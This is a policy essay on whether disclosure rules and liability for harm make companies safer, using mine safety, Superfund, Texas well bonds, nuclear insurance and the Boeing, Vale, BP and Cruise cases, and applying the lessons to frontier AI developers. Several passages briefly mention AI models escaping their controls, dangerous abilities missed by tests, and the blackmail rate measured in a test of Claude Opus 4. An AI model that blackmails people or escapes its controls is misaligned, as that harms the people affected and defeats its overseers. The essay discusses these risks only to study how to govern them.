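Surgery report cards had all of these and still hurt the sickest patients. A standard measure is not enough if the people being measured can choose which cases it includes. Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with an illness, instead of only those who have an operation, so that surgeons can't choose which cases count.

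The water reports suggest that outside readers may matter less than one would expect. If the water systems improved because they had to track their own failures, a report could do some good even if hardly anyone reads it. But this explanation is only the researchers' best guess, and it assumes that the organisation wants to fix what it finds.

### Applying the conditions to AI

Some harms from AI, such as break-ins and fraud, can be counted, but there are few frontier developers. Suppose their models cause 20 serious security incidents a year. A disclosure rule as effective as the one for mines would prevent two or three of them, but a count of that size commonly varies by four or five in either direction by chance, so it might take years to tell that the rule was working. As with data breaches, the number of incidents that developers report would probably rise at first, and the press might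 conclude that AI had become more dangerous. Figures collected from victims would be a better guide.

Catastrophes are too rare to count, so a disclosure rule aimed at them would have to rely on counts of warning signs, such as models escaping their controls or tests missing a dangerous ability. Mine-safety citations are also warning signs, but Christensen and colleagues could check that injuries fell along with citations, and nobody can yet make that check for AI catastrophes.

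AI developers also lack a standard measure, because each writes its own safety framework and chooses most of its own tests. The blackmail rate in Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4 can't be compared with a rival's figure from an easier scenario. A developer that had to publish its share of passed tests could drop the hard ones, as the surgeons did with hard cases. If the rule covered only public releases, the developer could also avoid reporting on its most worrying model by not releasing it. Running the same tests on every model above a certain amount of computing power, released or not, would be the equivalent of reporting on every heart-attack patient.

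Federal inspectors visit each underground mine at least four times a year, and a mine operator who hides an injury can go to prison. The Illinois audits will be a weaker check on AI developers because each developer chooses its own auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system.

A second problem with an incident rule is that a careless company may not know what it should report. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) notes that organisations with weak security may never detect a breach. Home Depot apparently learned of its breach only when a journalist revealed it, months after the theft began. Likewise, a developer that barely monitors its models would have a clean record and look better than one that monitors them closely. An incident rule therefore needs to set a minimum level of monitoring that somebody outside the company can check.

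Frontier AI better meets the condition that readers of a disclosure can act on it, at least in some respects. Its investors follow SEC filings closely. If an incident report lowered Anthropic's share price by the 0.7% seen after imminent-danger orders at mines, shareholders would lose about $10 billion on paper, thousands of times the largest Illinois fine. The comparison with mines is loose, since an imminent-danger order can interrupt production and an AI incident may not. The founders' voting control also protects them from being replaced over such a loss.

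Skilled AI researchers may be the better counterpart to Johnson's unionised workers. They are hard to replace and can leave for a competitor, so a developer has reason to care what they read about it. Publicity should be easy to get, because a serious incident at a frontier developer makes national news. OSHA's press releases, by contrast, may have been weakened by the decline of unions and local newspapers, as the American Economic Association's summary of Johnson's article warns. But national coverage also means that a formal report might add little to what rivals and employees already know.

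The people most at risk have fewer ways to respond to a disclosure. Someone who learns that her card number was stolen can cancel the card. A hospital that learns of a model with new hacking abilities can fix its software, if the warning is specific and early enough. But after a warning that a developer may lose control of its next model, almost nobody could do anything useful except press the government to act.

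The mine rule is a practical template for a disclosure rule covering listed AI developers because it has no materiality test. A similar rule could require a developer to report that a model had escaped its controls even if the incident cost the company nothing, which ordinary disclosure law might not require.

Such a rule might also slow a developer down. If its staff became 7.1% less productive, as the coal miners did, it would need about four extra weeks to finish a year's work. That is longer than the three-week safety test in the earlier examples, and a rival exempt from the rule would not face this delay. If Congress wrote the rule into securities law, as it did for mines, Anthropic would have to comply at once, while OpenAI would be exempt as long as it stayed private and did not have to file reports with the SEC.

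## Studies of liability for harm

A disclosure rule works only if someone reads the disclosure and reacts to it, whereas under harm liability a company must pay the people it injured even if investors, customers and employees never notice the injury. But in the model of the judgment-proof company, the threat of having to pay works only up to the amount the company can lose. Several natural experiments have tested this prediction, using legal changes that altered how much owners or managers stood to lose.

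### Toxic waste and parent companies

The Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners and operators of a polluted site pay to clean it up, even if the site closed long ago. The average cleanup costs $43 million, and some cost far more. The EPA claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical and $3.6 billion from the mining company Asarco. Both went bankrupt, and the agency recovered only a fraction of what it claimed.

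Many polluting plants belong to subsidiaries, so it matters whether the parent company has to pay when a subsidiary can't. Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent was liable. In some regions a parent could be liable because it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. In others it was liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. Since then, a parent has had to pay only if it abused the corporate form or ran the polluting facility itself.

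*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares plants in regions where the ruling gave parent companies new protection with plants in regions where it changed little. The data cover nearly 7,000 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. The main estimates compare plants with the same parent, so differences between companies can't explain the result. Ground pollution, the kind Superfund mainly deals with, rose by 5% to 9% at the newly protected plants relative to the others.

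The plants didn't produce more or hire more people. They made at least 15% fewer changes to equipment and processes that would have reduced pollution. Plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from the ruling, showed no increase. Air and water pollution didn't change detectably.

Akey and Appel also found that the increase came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills, and that it was larger where the parent was close to financial distress. At plants with listed parents, it was about 17%. These comparisons are less reliable than the main result because the groups differed in other ways before the ruling.

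The plants report their own pollution, though the EPA can penalise false reports. About 85% of the records show no ground pollution, so the average percentage depends partly on how the statistical model handles zeros. But pollution also rose at plants that were already polluting the ground before the ruling. A more serious limit is that the comparison relies on only eleven court regions, and something else could have raised pollution in the regions the ruling affected. Leaving out each region in turn didn't change the result, which makes another cause less likely.

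### Bankers who married after the law changed

In nineteenth-century New England, a bank's failure could cost its managers part of their personal wealth, including property that came from their wives. New marital property laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only if the couple married after the law took effect. Two bankers in the same town could therefore have different amounts at stake if one married before the law and the other after it.

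In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) found that between 1867 and 1880, banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to admit losses. These banks also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

Marriage dates are not random, since a banker who married later was probably younger or had married before. But the effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most, which age alone would not obviously explain. The harm also fell partly on depositors, who, unlike the neighbours of a chemical plant, had chosen to deal with the bank.

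This evidence is about managers' own money, which the pollution study could not measure. The founders of an AI developer may have nearly all their wealth in its shares and could lose it in an accident that ruins the company. Once the company is listed, they can sell some of those shares to diversify. This reduces how much they could lose in an accident, because injured outsiders normally have no claim on the proceeds.

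### Texas oil producers and their bonds

An oil producer that goes out of business without plugging its wells leaves orphan wells, which can leak until the state plugs them. In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every producer to guarantee part of the plugging cost in advance with cash, a bond or a letter of credit. Each producer had to comply when it renewed its annual licence between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so producers couldn't choose when the rule began to apply to them.

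Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that the rule improved small producers' environmental record and cut their output, most of which moved to larger companies with better records. Many of the smallest producers left the industry. These are the shares of established producers that left in the year before the rule took effect and in the year it did:

| Size of producer | Year before | Bond year |
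|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Producers that left after the rule also abandoned fewer wells, with orphan wells falling from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water-protection rules fell by slightly less than a quarter per site operated. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that small drillers accounted for the improvement, while large ones showed no meaningful change. The improvement came partly from better practice and partly from the worst offenders leaving.

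Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. That figure deserves more caution because Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual producers and instead compared the whole state before and after June 2001, when the law had passed but no producer yet had to comply. Using Louisiana as a comparison cuts the estimate to 51%, with a wide margin of error.

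The size of these effects is puzzling because the bonds were small. A Texas producer with up to ten wells had to post a $25,000 bond, according to McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026) cites a federal estimate that plugging a well and restoring the land costs $71,000 on average. At that price, the bond would cover 3.5% of the $710,000 cost for ten wells.

How bond companies choose their customers probably explains much of the effect. An insurer expects to pay some claims and spreads the cost over everyone's premiums. A bond company that has to pay demands the money back from the producer, so it tries to accept only customers for whom it will never have to pay. *Testimony of Douglas R. Emerick* (Emerick, 2025), given for New Mexico's oil industry association, describes how bond companies examine a producer's accounts and working capital and decide how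 much collateral to demand. A fifth of Texas producers had annual revenue below about $26,600, so a $25,000 cash deposit would have taken nearly a year's revenue or more. Even a small bond could therefore drive out a company that couldn't find anyone to guarantee it.

A small bond does much less to cover the cost of plugging the wells that companies still abandon. *Managing Environmental Liability* compared bonds with actual plugging costs in 13 states and found that in 11 of those states the bonds were too small to cover the average orphan well. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* reported that 31 companies worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy in Texas in one year around the start of the pandemic, and that a wave of abandoned wells followed.

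Companies can also pass the liability to a company less able to pay. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that wells with little revenue left are especially likely to be sold, often to companies with lower revenue than the seller. The new owners produce about as much as expected but are less likely to plug the well. Some of these sales are surely efficient, since a small company may run an old well more cheaply, but they also relieve the seller of a cleanup bill that the buyer may never pay.

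### A company that could pay and polluted anyway

Responsibility for an oil well is fairly easy to establish because the state has a record of its operator. Tracing landfill waste to a company can be harder, but the waste stays in the ground, where investigators can find it. Liability may work much less well when the company that did the damage also holds most of the evidence.

DuPont used the chemical C8 to make Teflon and contaminated drinking water near its plant in West Virginia. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales (2017) studied internal company documents that lawsuits later made public. They concluded that polluting had been a rational decision for DuPont, given its chance of being caught, even though preventing the pollution would have cost less than the damage to people's health. DuPont had enough assets to pay damages, and the episode cost it around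 $1 billion, but only decades after managers had made the important decisions.

This is a single case, and it came to light because the pollution was discovered, so it can't show how often solvent companies escape liability. It does suggest why people harmed by AI may have trouble proving who is responsible. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers through a rented server, the hospital may not be able to tell which company's model did it, and the developer's logs may be the only proof. A rule requiring developers to keep those logs and produce them after an incident could deter risk-taking more than a higher limit on damages would.

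### Implants, small aircraft and the costs of liability

Liability can also stop people from making useful things. In the 1980s, a small company called Vitek sold jaw implants that contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. The implants broke down and injured many patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so the patients sued DuPont, which could afford to pay damages but had only supplied the raw material. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but defending them was very expensive. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants, because the sales were tiny compared with the legal risk.

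Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the lawsuits began. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. The suppliers' own patenting of new polymers showed no clear drop, probably because implants were such a small part of their market. The damage therefore fell on implant makers, many of whom had done nothing wrong, and on future patients. (Congress protected material suppliers from most such suits in 1998.)

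Patents are an imperfect measure of what patients lost. Some of the implants that were never developed might have been dangerous, and the study doesn't measure how many people a better one would have helped. But it shows that a company can face liability for a product its customer makes, and that it may respond by no longer supplying that customer.

The evidence from small aircraft is stranger. American manufacturers faced so many lawsuits that Cessna stopped building piston-engine planes in 1986. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred most claims against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. If liability had been keeping those planes safe, one might expect more accidents after the act passed.

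Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found by contrast that a plane's probability of an accident fell when it passed the age limit for the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer had designed and built the plane long before, so the change had to come mostly from owners and pilots. They could no longer count on compensation from the manufacturer, and the evidence on their behaviour suggests they took more care.

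Helland and Tabarrok's result doesn't show whether liability had made the manufacturers design better planes in the first place. It also concerns victims who could prevent the accident themselves. A company that gives an AI agent access to its payroll can limit what the agent may do, and might be careless about this if it expected full compensation, but a stranger whose bank the agent attacks can do much less to prevent the harm. The 1994 act makes a similar distinction by still letting people on the ground sue over an old plane that crashes into them.

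Liability can also change a company in ways that have little to do with safety. Gormley and Matsa (2010), in *Growing Out of Trouble*, studied companies after scientists identified a chemical in their workplaces as a carcinogen. The companies, particularly those with weak finances, tended to buy large, unrelated businesses that brought in steady cash. Their share prices fell when they announced the purchases. Managers seem to have been protecting themselves against the company's collapse.

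### Nuclear power and the shared bill

In the 1950s, American utilities would not build nuclear reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the full risk. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which still applies in amended form. The operator of a large reactor site must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, spread over several years. There are roughly 95 such reactors, so these payments could total about $15 billion, plus a surcharge for legal costs.

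The act caps the industry's liability at that total. In return, operators give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The arrangement also covers suppliers, which concentrates claims in one place and avoids lawsuits like those DuPont faced over jaw implants. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has passed 10 trillion yen, several times the size of the pool.

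Supporters of the act argue that shared payments gave operators a reason to monitor one another. American operators do this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Teams that include engineers from other utilities inspect each plant, the institute grades it, and chief executives hear the results in private. The industry's mutual insurer required operators to belong to the institute before it would cover damage to their own plants. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell sharply during the 1980s.

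Three Mile Island explains the industry's inspection scheme better than the act's shared payments do. Operators had learned from it that an accident at one plant could turn regulators and the public against all of them. The dates don't fit the shared payments, which Congress introduced in 1975, four years before there was an inspection scheme. When the industry founded the institute, an operator owed at most $5 million per reactor for another operator's accident, and Congress didn't raise that limit substantially until 1988.

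A rough calculation shows how weak the shared payment is even today. If there is a 1% chance each year of an accident large enough to trigger the full payment, the owner of one reactor expects to pay about $1.6 million a year. If the same accident led the government to close every reactor for five years, as happened to many reactors in Japan after Fukushima, the owner of a reactor that earns $300 million a year would expect to lose $15 million a year in revenue, more than nine times the expected payment.

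Safety regulation probably also had a large effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, keeps its own inspectors at each plant and can order a shutdown. After Three Mile Island, it imposed many new requirements while the institute was getting started. Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how the institute criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant, for years with little effect. Serious change came after the commission closed the plant in 1987 because control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the owner's board, and the top executives left.

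Rees's account suggests that peer inspection and regulation strengthened each other, and that the inspectors got results partly because the regulator backed them. Nobody can measure how much each contributed, because every American reactor had the same regulator and liability rules.

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a version of the nuclear arrangement for AI. A frontier developer would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, and would have to insure that liability. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers, advise on prevention and lobby for stricter regulation. Insurance could also correct for optimism. If several developers imperfectly estimate the danger of a release, the one that most underestimates it is the most likely to go ahead, but its insurance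 premium would not depend on its own estimate.

Trout says the scheme would not replace regulation, which answers part of the objection about who deserves credit for nuclear safety. But some features of the nuclear industry would be hard to copy. Most utilities in 1979 sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices, so an operator that admitted a mistake didn't lose customers to the utilities whose engineers inspected it. AI developers would be showing their models and methods to direct competitors. Nuclear insurers could also study reactors of broadly similar design, while an AI developer may change its models several times a year.

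Shared payments might still work better in AI than they did in nuclear power, if they were large enough. Suppose six developers each owed up to $100 billion after an accident at any one of them. Victims could collect up to $600 billion, which is 30 times the $20 billion that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats as feasible for insurers. If each developer had a 1% chance of such an accident in a year, each would expect to lose about $5 billion a year from its five rivals' accidents, which would give it a serious reason to care about their testing. However, one bad accident could lower the value of all six companies just when they had to raise the money.

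### A trillion-dollar developer and a small one

In these studies, people behaved differently when they had more or less of their own money at stake. The DuPont case shows that having money at stake isn't enough if victims can't trace the harm. A developer worth $1.5 trillion is most like the large Texas drillers, who barely reacted when the state required bonds. They could probably already pay for most of the damage they might do. If a court can connect a $2 billion hospital outage to the developer's model, existing liability gives the developer a strong reason to prevent it, and compulsory insurance would add little.

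The developer could weaken that incentive by moving risky products into a subsidiary. Suppose the subsidiary has $1 billion and one of its AI agents causes $50 billion in damage. If the victims can collect only from the subsidiary, they lose at least 98% of what they are owed. The *Bestfoods* evidence suggests that some managers would take less care under such protection. The protection would be less reliable for an AI developer than for a chemical company, though, because the parent would usually have trained the model itself, and a parent remains liable for its own carelessness.

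Market value can also overstate how much a developer has to lose. Anthropic has committed to spend far more than it holds in cash, and a company that depends on fast growth to meet its commitments could be in trouble well before its share price reaches zero. Akey and Appel found the strongest response among parents close to distress, so liability might restrain a developer least when it is short of cash. Where victims rank in a bankruptcy also matters. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) recounts that courts let bankrupt companies shed cleanup duties like other debts until the *Apex Oil* decision of 2008, which did not allow it. A similar rule for AI accidents would put more of the loss on lenders, who could then demand safeguards before lending.

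None of the natural experiments involved harm on the scale of a $10 trillion accident. Nuclear power is the closest precedent for planning for a catastrophe that no single company could pay for, and Congress addressed that risk with both a regulator and insurance.

A start-up with $20 million that adapts a freely available model is more like the smallest Texas producers. If its product does $2 billion of damage, it can pay for at most 1% of it. A compulsory bond could have a large effect even if it covered little of the harm, because the bond company would have to examine the start-up before issuing it. But bond companies have decades of experience with oil wells and none with dangerous AI models. They might demand the bond's full amount in cash, and careful start-ups would then leave the market along with reckless ones.

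Texas accepted a similar tradeoff, and most of the lost output moved to companies with better records. In AI, the lost business would go to a handful of large developers whose safety records are hard to compare. A bond rule would also need to stop developers from selling risky products to companies that can't pay for the harm, as oil producers do with old wells. Superfund handles this by letting the government pursue previous owners as well as current ones.

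Even without a bond rule, people injured by a start-up's product will look for someone who can pay, and the obvious target is the large developer whose model the product uses. That gives the developer a reason to check what its customers are doing. If checking costs more than the business is worth, the developer may stop supplying them, as DuPont did, including customers in fields such as medicine where the product could do a lot of good.

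## Case histories: Boeing, Vale, BP and Cruise

Boeing, Vale, BP and General Motors, which owned the robotaxi company Cruise, all had shares or share certificates trading in New York when their accidents happened. They had outside auditors and could pay for almost any harm they were likely to cause. Their histories therefore show how disclosure and liability rules affect companies that are not judgment-proof.

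### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down automatically. It originally relied on a single sensor, so a faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane, although it let Boeing employees do much of the checking. Boeing was also legally accountable to investors for its public statements and to airlines and passengers for defects.

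A month after the first crash, Boeing issued a press release that highlighted evidence of pilot error and poor maintenance and called the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC (2022), an internal review had already concluded that MCAS was an ongoing safety issue, and Boeing had begun to redesign it. Six weeks after the second crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that nothing had slipped through certification, although he knew of information that called this into question.

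The SEC found that Boeing and Muilenburg had acted negligently, which is enough for some of the fraud charges the agency can bring but not for an investor's suit under Rule 10b-5. Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million for the benefit of investors, without admitting or denying the findings.

If Boeing's November 2018 press release had been candid with investors, regulators might have grounded the plane before the second crash, which killed 157 people. But the SEC didn't penalize Boeing until almost four years after the release, and the penalty was for its statements after the first crash, not for the plane's design.

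Other costs were much larger. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The settlement included $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. Regulators had also grounded the plane, which could not fly passengers in the United States for 20 months. Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the grounding would cost it $18.6 billion.

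### The oversight duty, from Caremark to Boeing

Boeing's shareholders also sued its directors for failing in their oversight duty. The duty is named after Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, established the duty in an opinion approving a settlement in which Caremark's directors paid nothing.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said directors breach the duty if they fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore it. The court treated both as disloyalty to the company. A Delaware company may excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. Even so, judges dismissed most suits alleging such breaches until 2019.

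In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Listeria bacteria had spread through its plants in 2015, and three people had died. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received test results showing listeria, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them.

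Blue Bell's directors argued that government inspectors already monitored food safety. The court answered that complying with regulations doesn't show that the board itself was monitoring safety, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains. So an AI developer's directors could not rely on a state safety audit alone. Blue Bell was privately held, as Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* notes, so the directors of a Delaware developer owe this duty to monitor safety even before the company lists any shares.

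Before suing, the Boeing shareholders used a Delaware law on access to company records to obtain more than 630,000 pages, which gave them unusually good evidence. Based on these records, they alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board did not regularly discuss it. The directors first discussed the Lion Air crash more than three weeks after it happened, on an optional call.

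In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the claim against the directors proceed on both grounds in *Stone*. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places her ruling in a series of Delaware cases that followed product-safety disasters. The directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, and the victims' families received none of it. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety expertise and to appoint an ombudsman to hear employees' concerns.

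These rulings give an AI developer's directors a strong reason to put model safety on the agenda and keep minutes of what they hear. They are less likely to change the directors' decisions, since a board that discusses an unfinished test can usually approve the release anyway.

The duty is also weaker where no law forbids the dangerous conduct. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored warnings about subprime mortgages, because judging business risks is part of a director's job. Blue Bell and Boeing, by contrast, were subject to detailed safety laws. Once the Illinois law takes effect, a shareholder could argue that directors who ignored repeated breaches of a developer's safety framework were tolerating illegal conduct, which is a much stronger claim than one of poor judgement.

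Future plaintiffs may have less evidence, because Delaware amended its records law in 2025 and now mostly limits shareholders to formal documents such as minutes and board presentations. Shareholders would usually be unable to obtain managers' messages about a skipped AI test.

### The door plug

By January 2024 Boeing had made most of the changes one would expect the lawsuits to prompt. Its board had created a safety committee in 2019, and the company had reorganised how employees reported safety problems. On 5 January a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after take-off. Nobody died, but the people on board were lucky that the plane was still climbing and the seats beside the hole were empty.

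Federal investigators found that Boeing's workers had removed the plug in the factory to repair rivets and had not replaced the four bolts that held it. Nobody had recorded the removal. The investigators blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. That February, an expert panel convened by the FAA reported that senior managers and other employees had very different views of the company's safety culture.

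This was a manufacturing error, not a repeat of MCAS, so Boeing may still have learned something from MCAS. But it happened two days before the end of a three-year agreement under which prosecutors had suspended the criminal charge on condition that Boeing improve its compliance. In May 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken that agreement. A year later the department and Boeing made a new one, worth about $1.1 billion, and a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

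After the door plug blowout, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 737 MAX planes a month, and didn't raise the limit until October 2025. Boeing therefore could not exceed that rate while it was still fixing its quality problems. An investor who wins damages for a false safety statement has no comparable power to slow a company down.

### Vale and the certified dam

Vale, a Brazilian iron-ore producer, owned half of the company that operated the Fundão dam, which burst near the town of Mariana in 2015 and killed 19 people. A new chief executive took office at Vale in 2017 with the motto "Mariana never again". In January 2019 Vale's dam at Brumadinho collapsed and released nearly 12 million cubic metres of mining waste, which killed 270 people, many of them in the company's dining hall.

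Brazilian rules required Vale to have outside engineers certify its dams. The German firm TÜV SÜD had certified the dam that collapsed only four months earlier, according to The Brazilian Report. Engineers judge such a dam partly by its safety factor, which is its strength divided by the load on it. A dam with a factor of 1 is on the verge of failing. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. Brazilian prosecutors allege that Vale dropped a consultant that would not approve the dam and turned to TÜV SÜD, which calculated a factor of 1.09 and signed the certification. TÜV SÜD has denied responsibility for the collapse.

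The certificates let Vale make a precise claim to investors, that all of its dams had been certified as stable. Vale also said that it followed the "strictest international practices". The SEC (2022) alleged that Vale had manipulated audits since 2016 and that it knew the dam fell short of international standards. Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims* (2022) reported that Vale denied the allegations and promised to fight them.

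Eleven months later Vale settled for $55.9 million. It neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing, and the SEC agreed not to oppose dismissal of its claims of intentional fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vale to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle SEC Suit* (2023). Only $25 million of the total was a penalty. The other $30.9 million was for gains the SEC said Vale had made, plus interest (SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023)). Vale had raised more than $1 billion in US debt markets while allegedly hiding the danger.

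Certification made Vale's investors worse informed, a worrying precedent for AI development. Without the certificates, Vale could only have praised its own safety in vague terms. An AI developer with a lenient auditor could likewise tell investors, accurately, that an outsider had approved every model.

Vale paid far more in Brazil, including a 2021 settlement with the state of Minas Gerais worth about $7 billion. It also changed how it stores waste. The Brumadinho dam was an "upstream" dam, built up in stages on top of settled waste. This design is cheap, but the waste can suddenly turn liquid. Vale announced within days of the collapse that it would take down its remaining upstream dams, and Brazil's mining regulator banned the design within weeks. By 2025 Vale had removed more than half of them. The SEC sued three years after Vale's announcement, so the lawsuit can't have prompted the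 decision. The ban, the deaths and the prospect of paying for another collapse are more likely reasons.

### BP: a first liability and a second disaster

BP's history is close to a direct test of whether paying for one disaster prevents another. In March 2005 workers at its refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. BP set aside at least $1.6 billion to compensate victims. It also pleaded guilty to a federal crime. In 2009 a judge fined it $50 million and put the subsidiary that ran the refinery on probation for three years.

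Tony Hayward, who became BP's chief executive in 2007, promised to focus on safety "like a laser", and the company told investors about a new safety system for its operations. Investors later alleged that BP had not made clear that the system excluded rigs it hired from contractors. BP had hired the Deepwater Horizon from a contractor to drill a well in the Gulf of Mexico.

On 20 April 2010, while the probation from Texas City was still running, the well blew out. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

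The rig was about six weeks behind schedule and was costing BP around $1 million a day. On the morning of the blowout, BP sent home a contractor's team that was there to test the cement sealing the well. The test would have taken up to 12 hours and cost about $128,000. President Obama's investigative commission listed skipping it among several decisions that saved time and may have added risk. It is uncertain whether the test would have prevented the accident, since companies often ran it later in the process. The crew should also have recognized the danger from a pressure test that evening, but they misread it.

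BP hadn't even made all the repairs it had promised at Texas City. In October 2009 the workplace-safety regulator proposed a further $87 million in fines, mostly because BP had failed to correct hazards as its earlier settlement required. BP had also relied too much on counts of ordinary injuries, which investigators of the 2005 explosion had called a misleading guide to the risk of a major accident. On the day of the blowout, managers from BP and the rig's owner were on board to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury.

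An AI developer could make the same mistake by counting the harmful requests its models refuse. That count is weak evidence of whether the models could escape its controls.

One explanation for the second disaster is that the first cost BP too little to deter another. BP earned about $22 billion in 2005, so the $1.6 billion for victims was roughly 7% of one year's profit. By early 2018, BP put the total cost of Deepwater Horizon at about $65 billion, including cleanup, compensation and government penalties. BP's share price halved within about two months of the disaster, and the company stopped paying dividends for the rest of 2010. American law capped some of the damages at $75 million unless BP had been grossly negligent, but BP waived the cap.

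Deepwater Horizon led to bigger changes. BP created a central safety division with the power to stop work, and for the last quarter of 2010 it based performance bonuses entirely on safety. It hasn't had a comparable disaster since, although a 2022 fire killed two workers at a refinery it ran in Ohio. The size of the bill may have made BP more careful, but the government's tighter rules for offshore wells may also explain the improvement, since no other company has had a blowout of that size in American waters either.

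Investors played a smaller part in the BP case. In 2012 BP agreed to pay the SEC $525 million for understating how fast the oil was flowing. As with Boeing, the SEC penalized statements the company made after the disaster began.

### Cruise: the company that stopped

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

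Cruise had spent that summer telling the public that its cars were safe. It had bought full-page newspaper advertisements that called humans "terrible drivers". Federal rules required it to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and California required permits for driverless cars.

The morning after the crash, Cruise employees described it to the federal regulator in a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a recording, but technical problems cut off the part that showed the dragging. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left it out, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office. Employees sent the regulator the full video the same day, but Cruise didn't correct the report and omitted the dragging again ten days later.

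Cruise's fines were small. It paid $500,000 to settle a criminal charge, $1.5 million to the federal regulator and $112,500 to a California agency. The injured woman reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million. As part of the criminal settlement, Cruise admitted submitting the false report and agreed to a safety compliance programme.

California's motor vehicle department had a far greater effect when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise disputed part of this account, but within days it took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. It then recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. GM's general counsel became one of Cruise's two presidents,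 which suggests that GM was worried about legal trouble.

In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion. Of the four cases, this is the best evidence that disclosure and liability rules constrain risk-taking, because a large listed company gave up a dangerous product after it had injured one person.

GM could have paid for any likely crash, so in theory it had the full incentive to be careful. But fear of injury claims is a poor explanation for the withdrawal. A hundred such accidents at $12 million each would cost $1.2 billion, while GM lost $2.7 billion on Cruise in 2023 and another $435 million in the third quarter of 2024. GM also invested another $850 million in June 2024, eight months after the crash, which it probably would not have done if it had already decided that the liability was too great.

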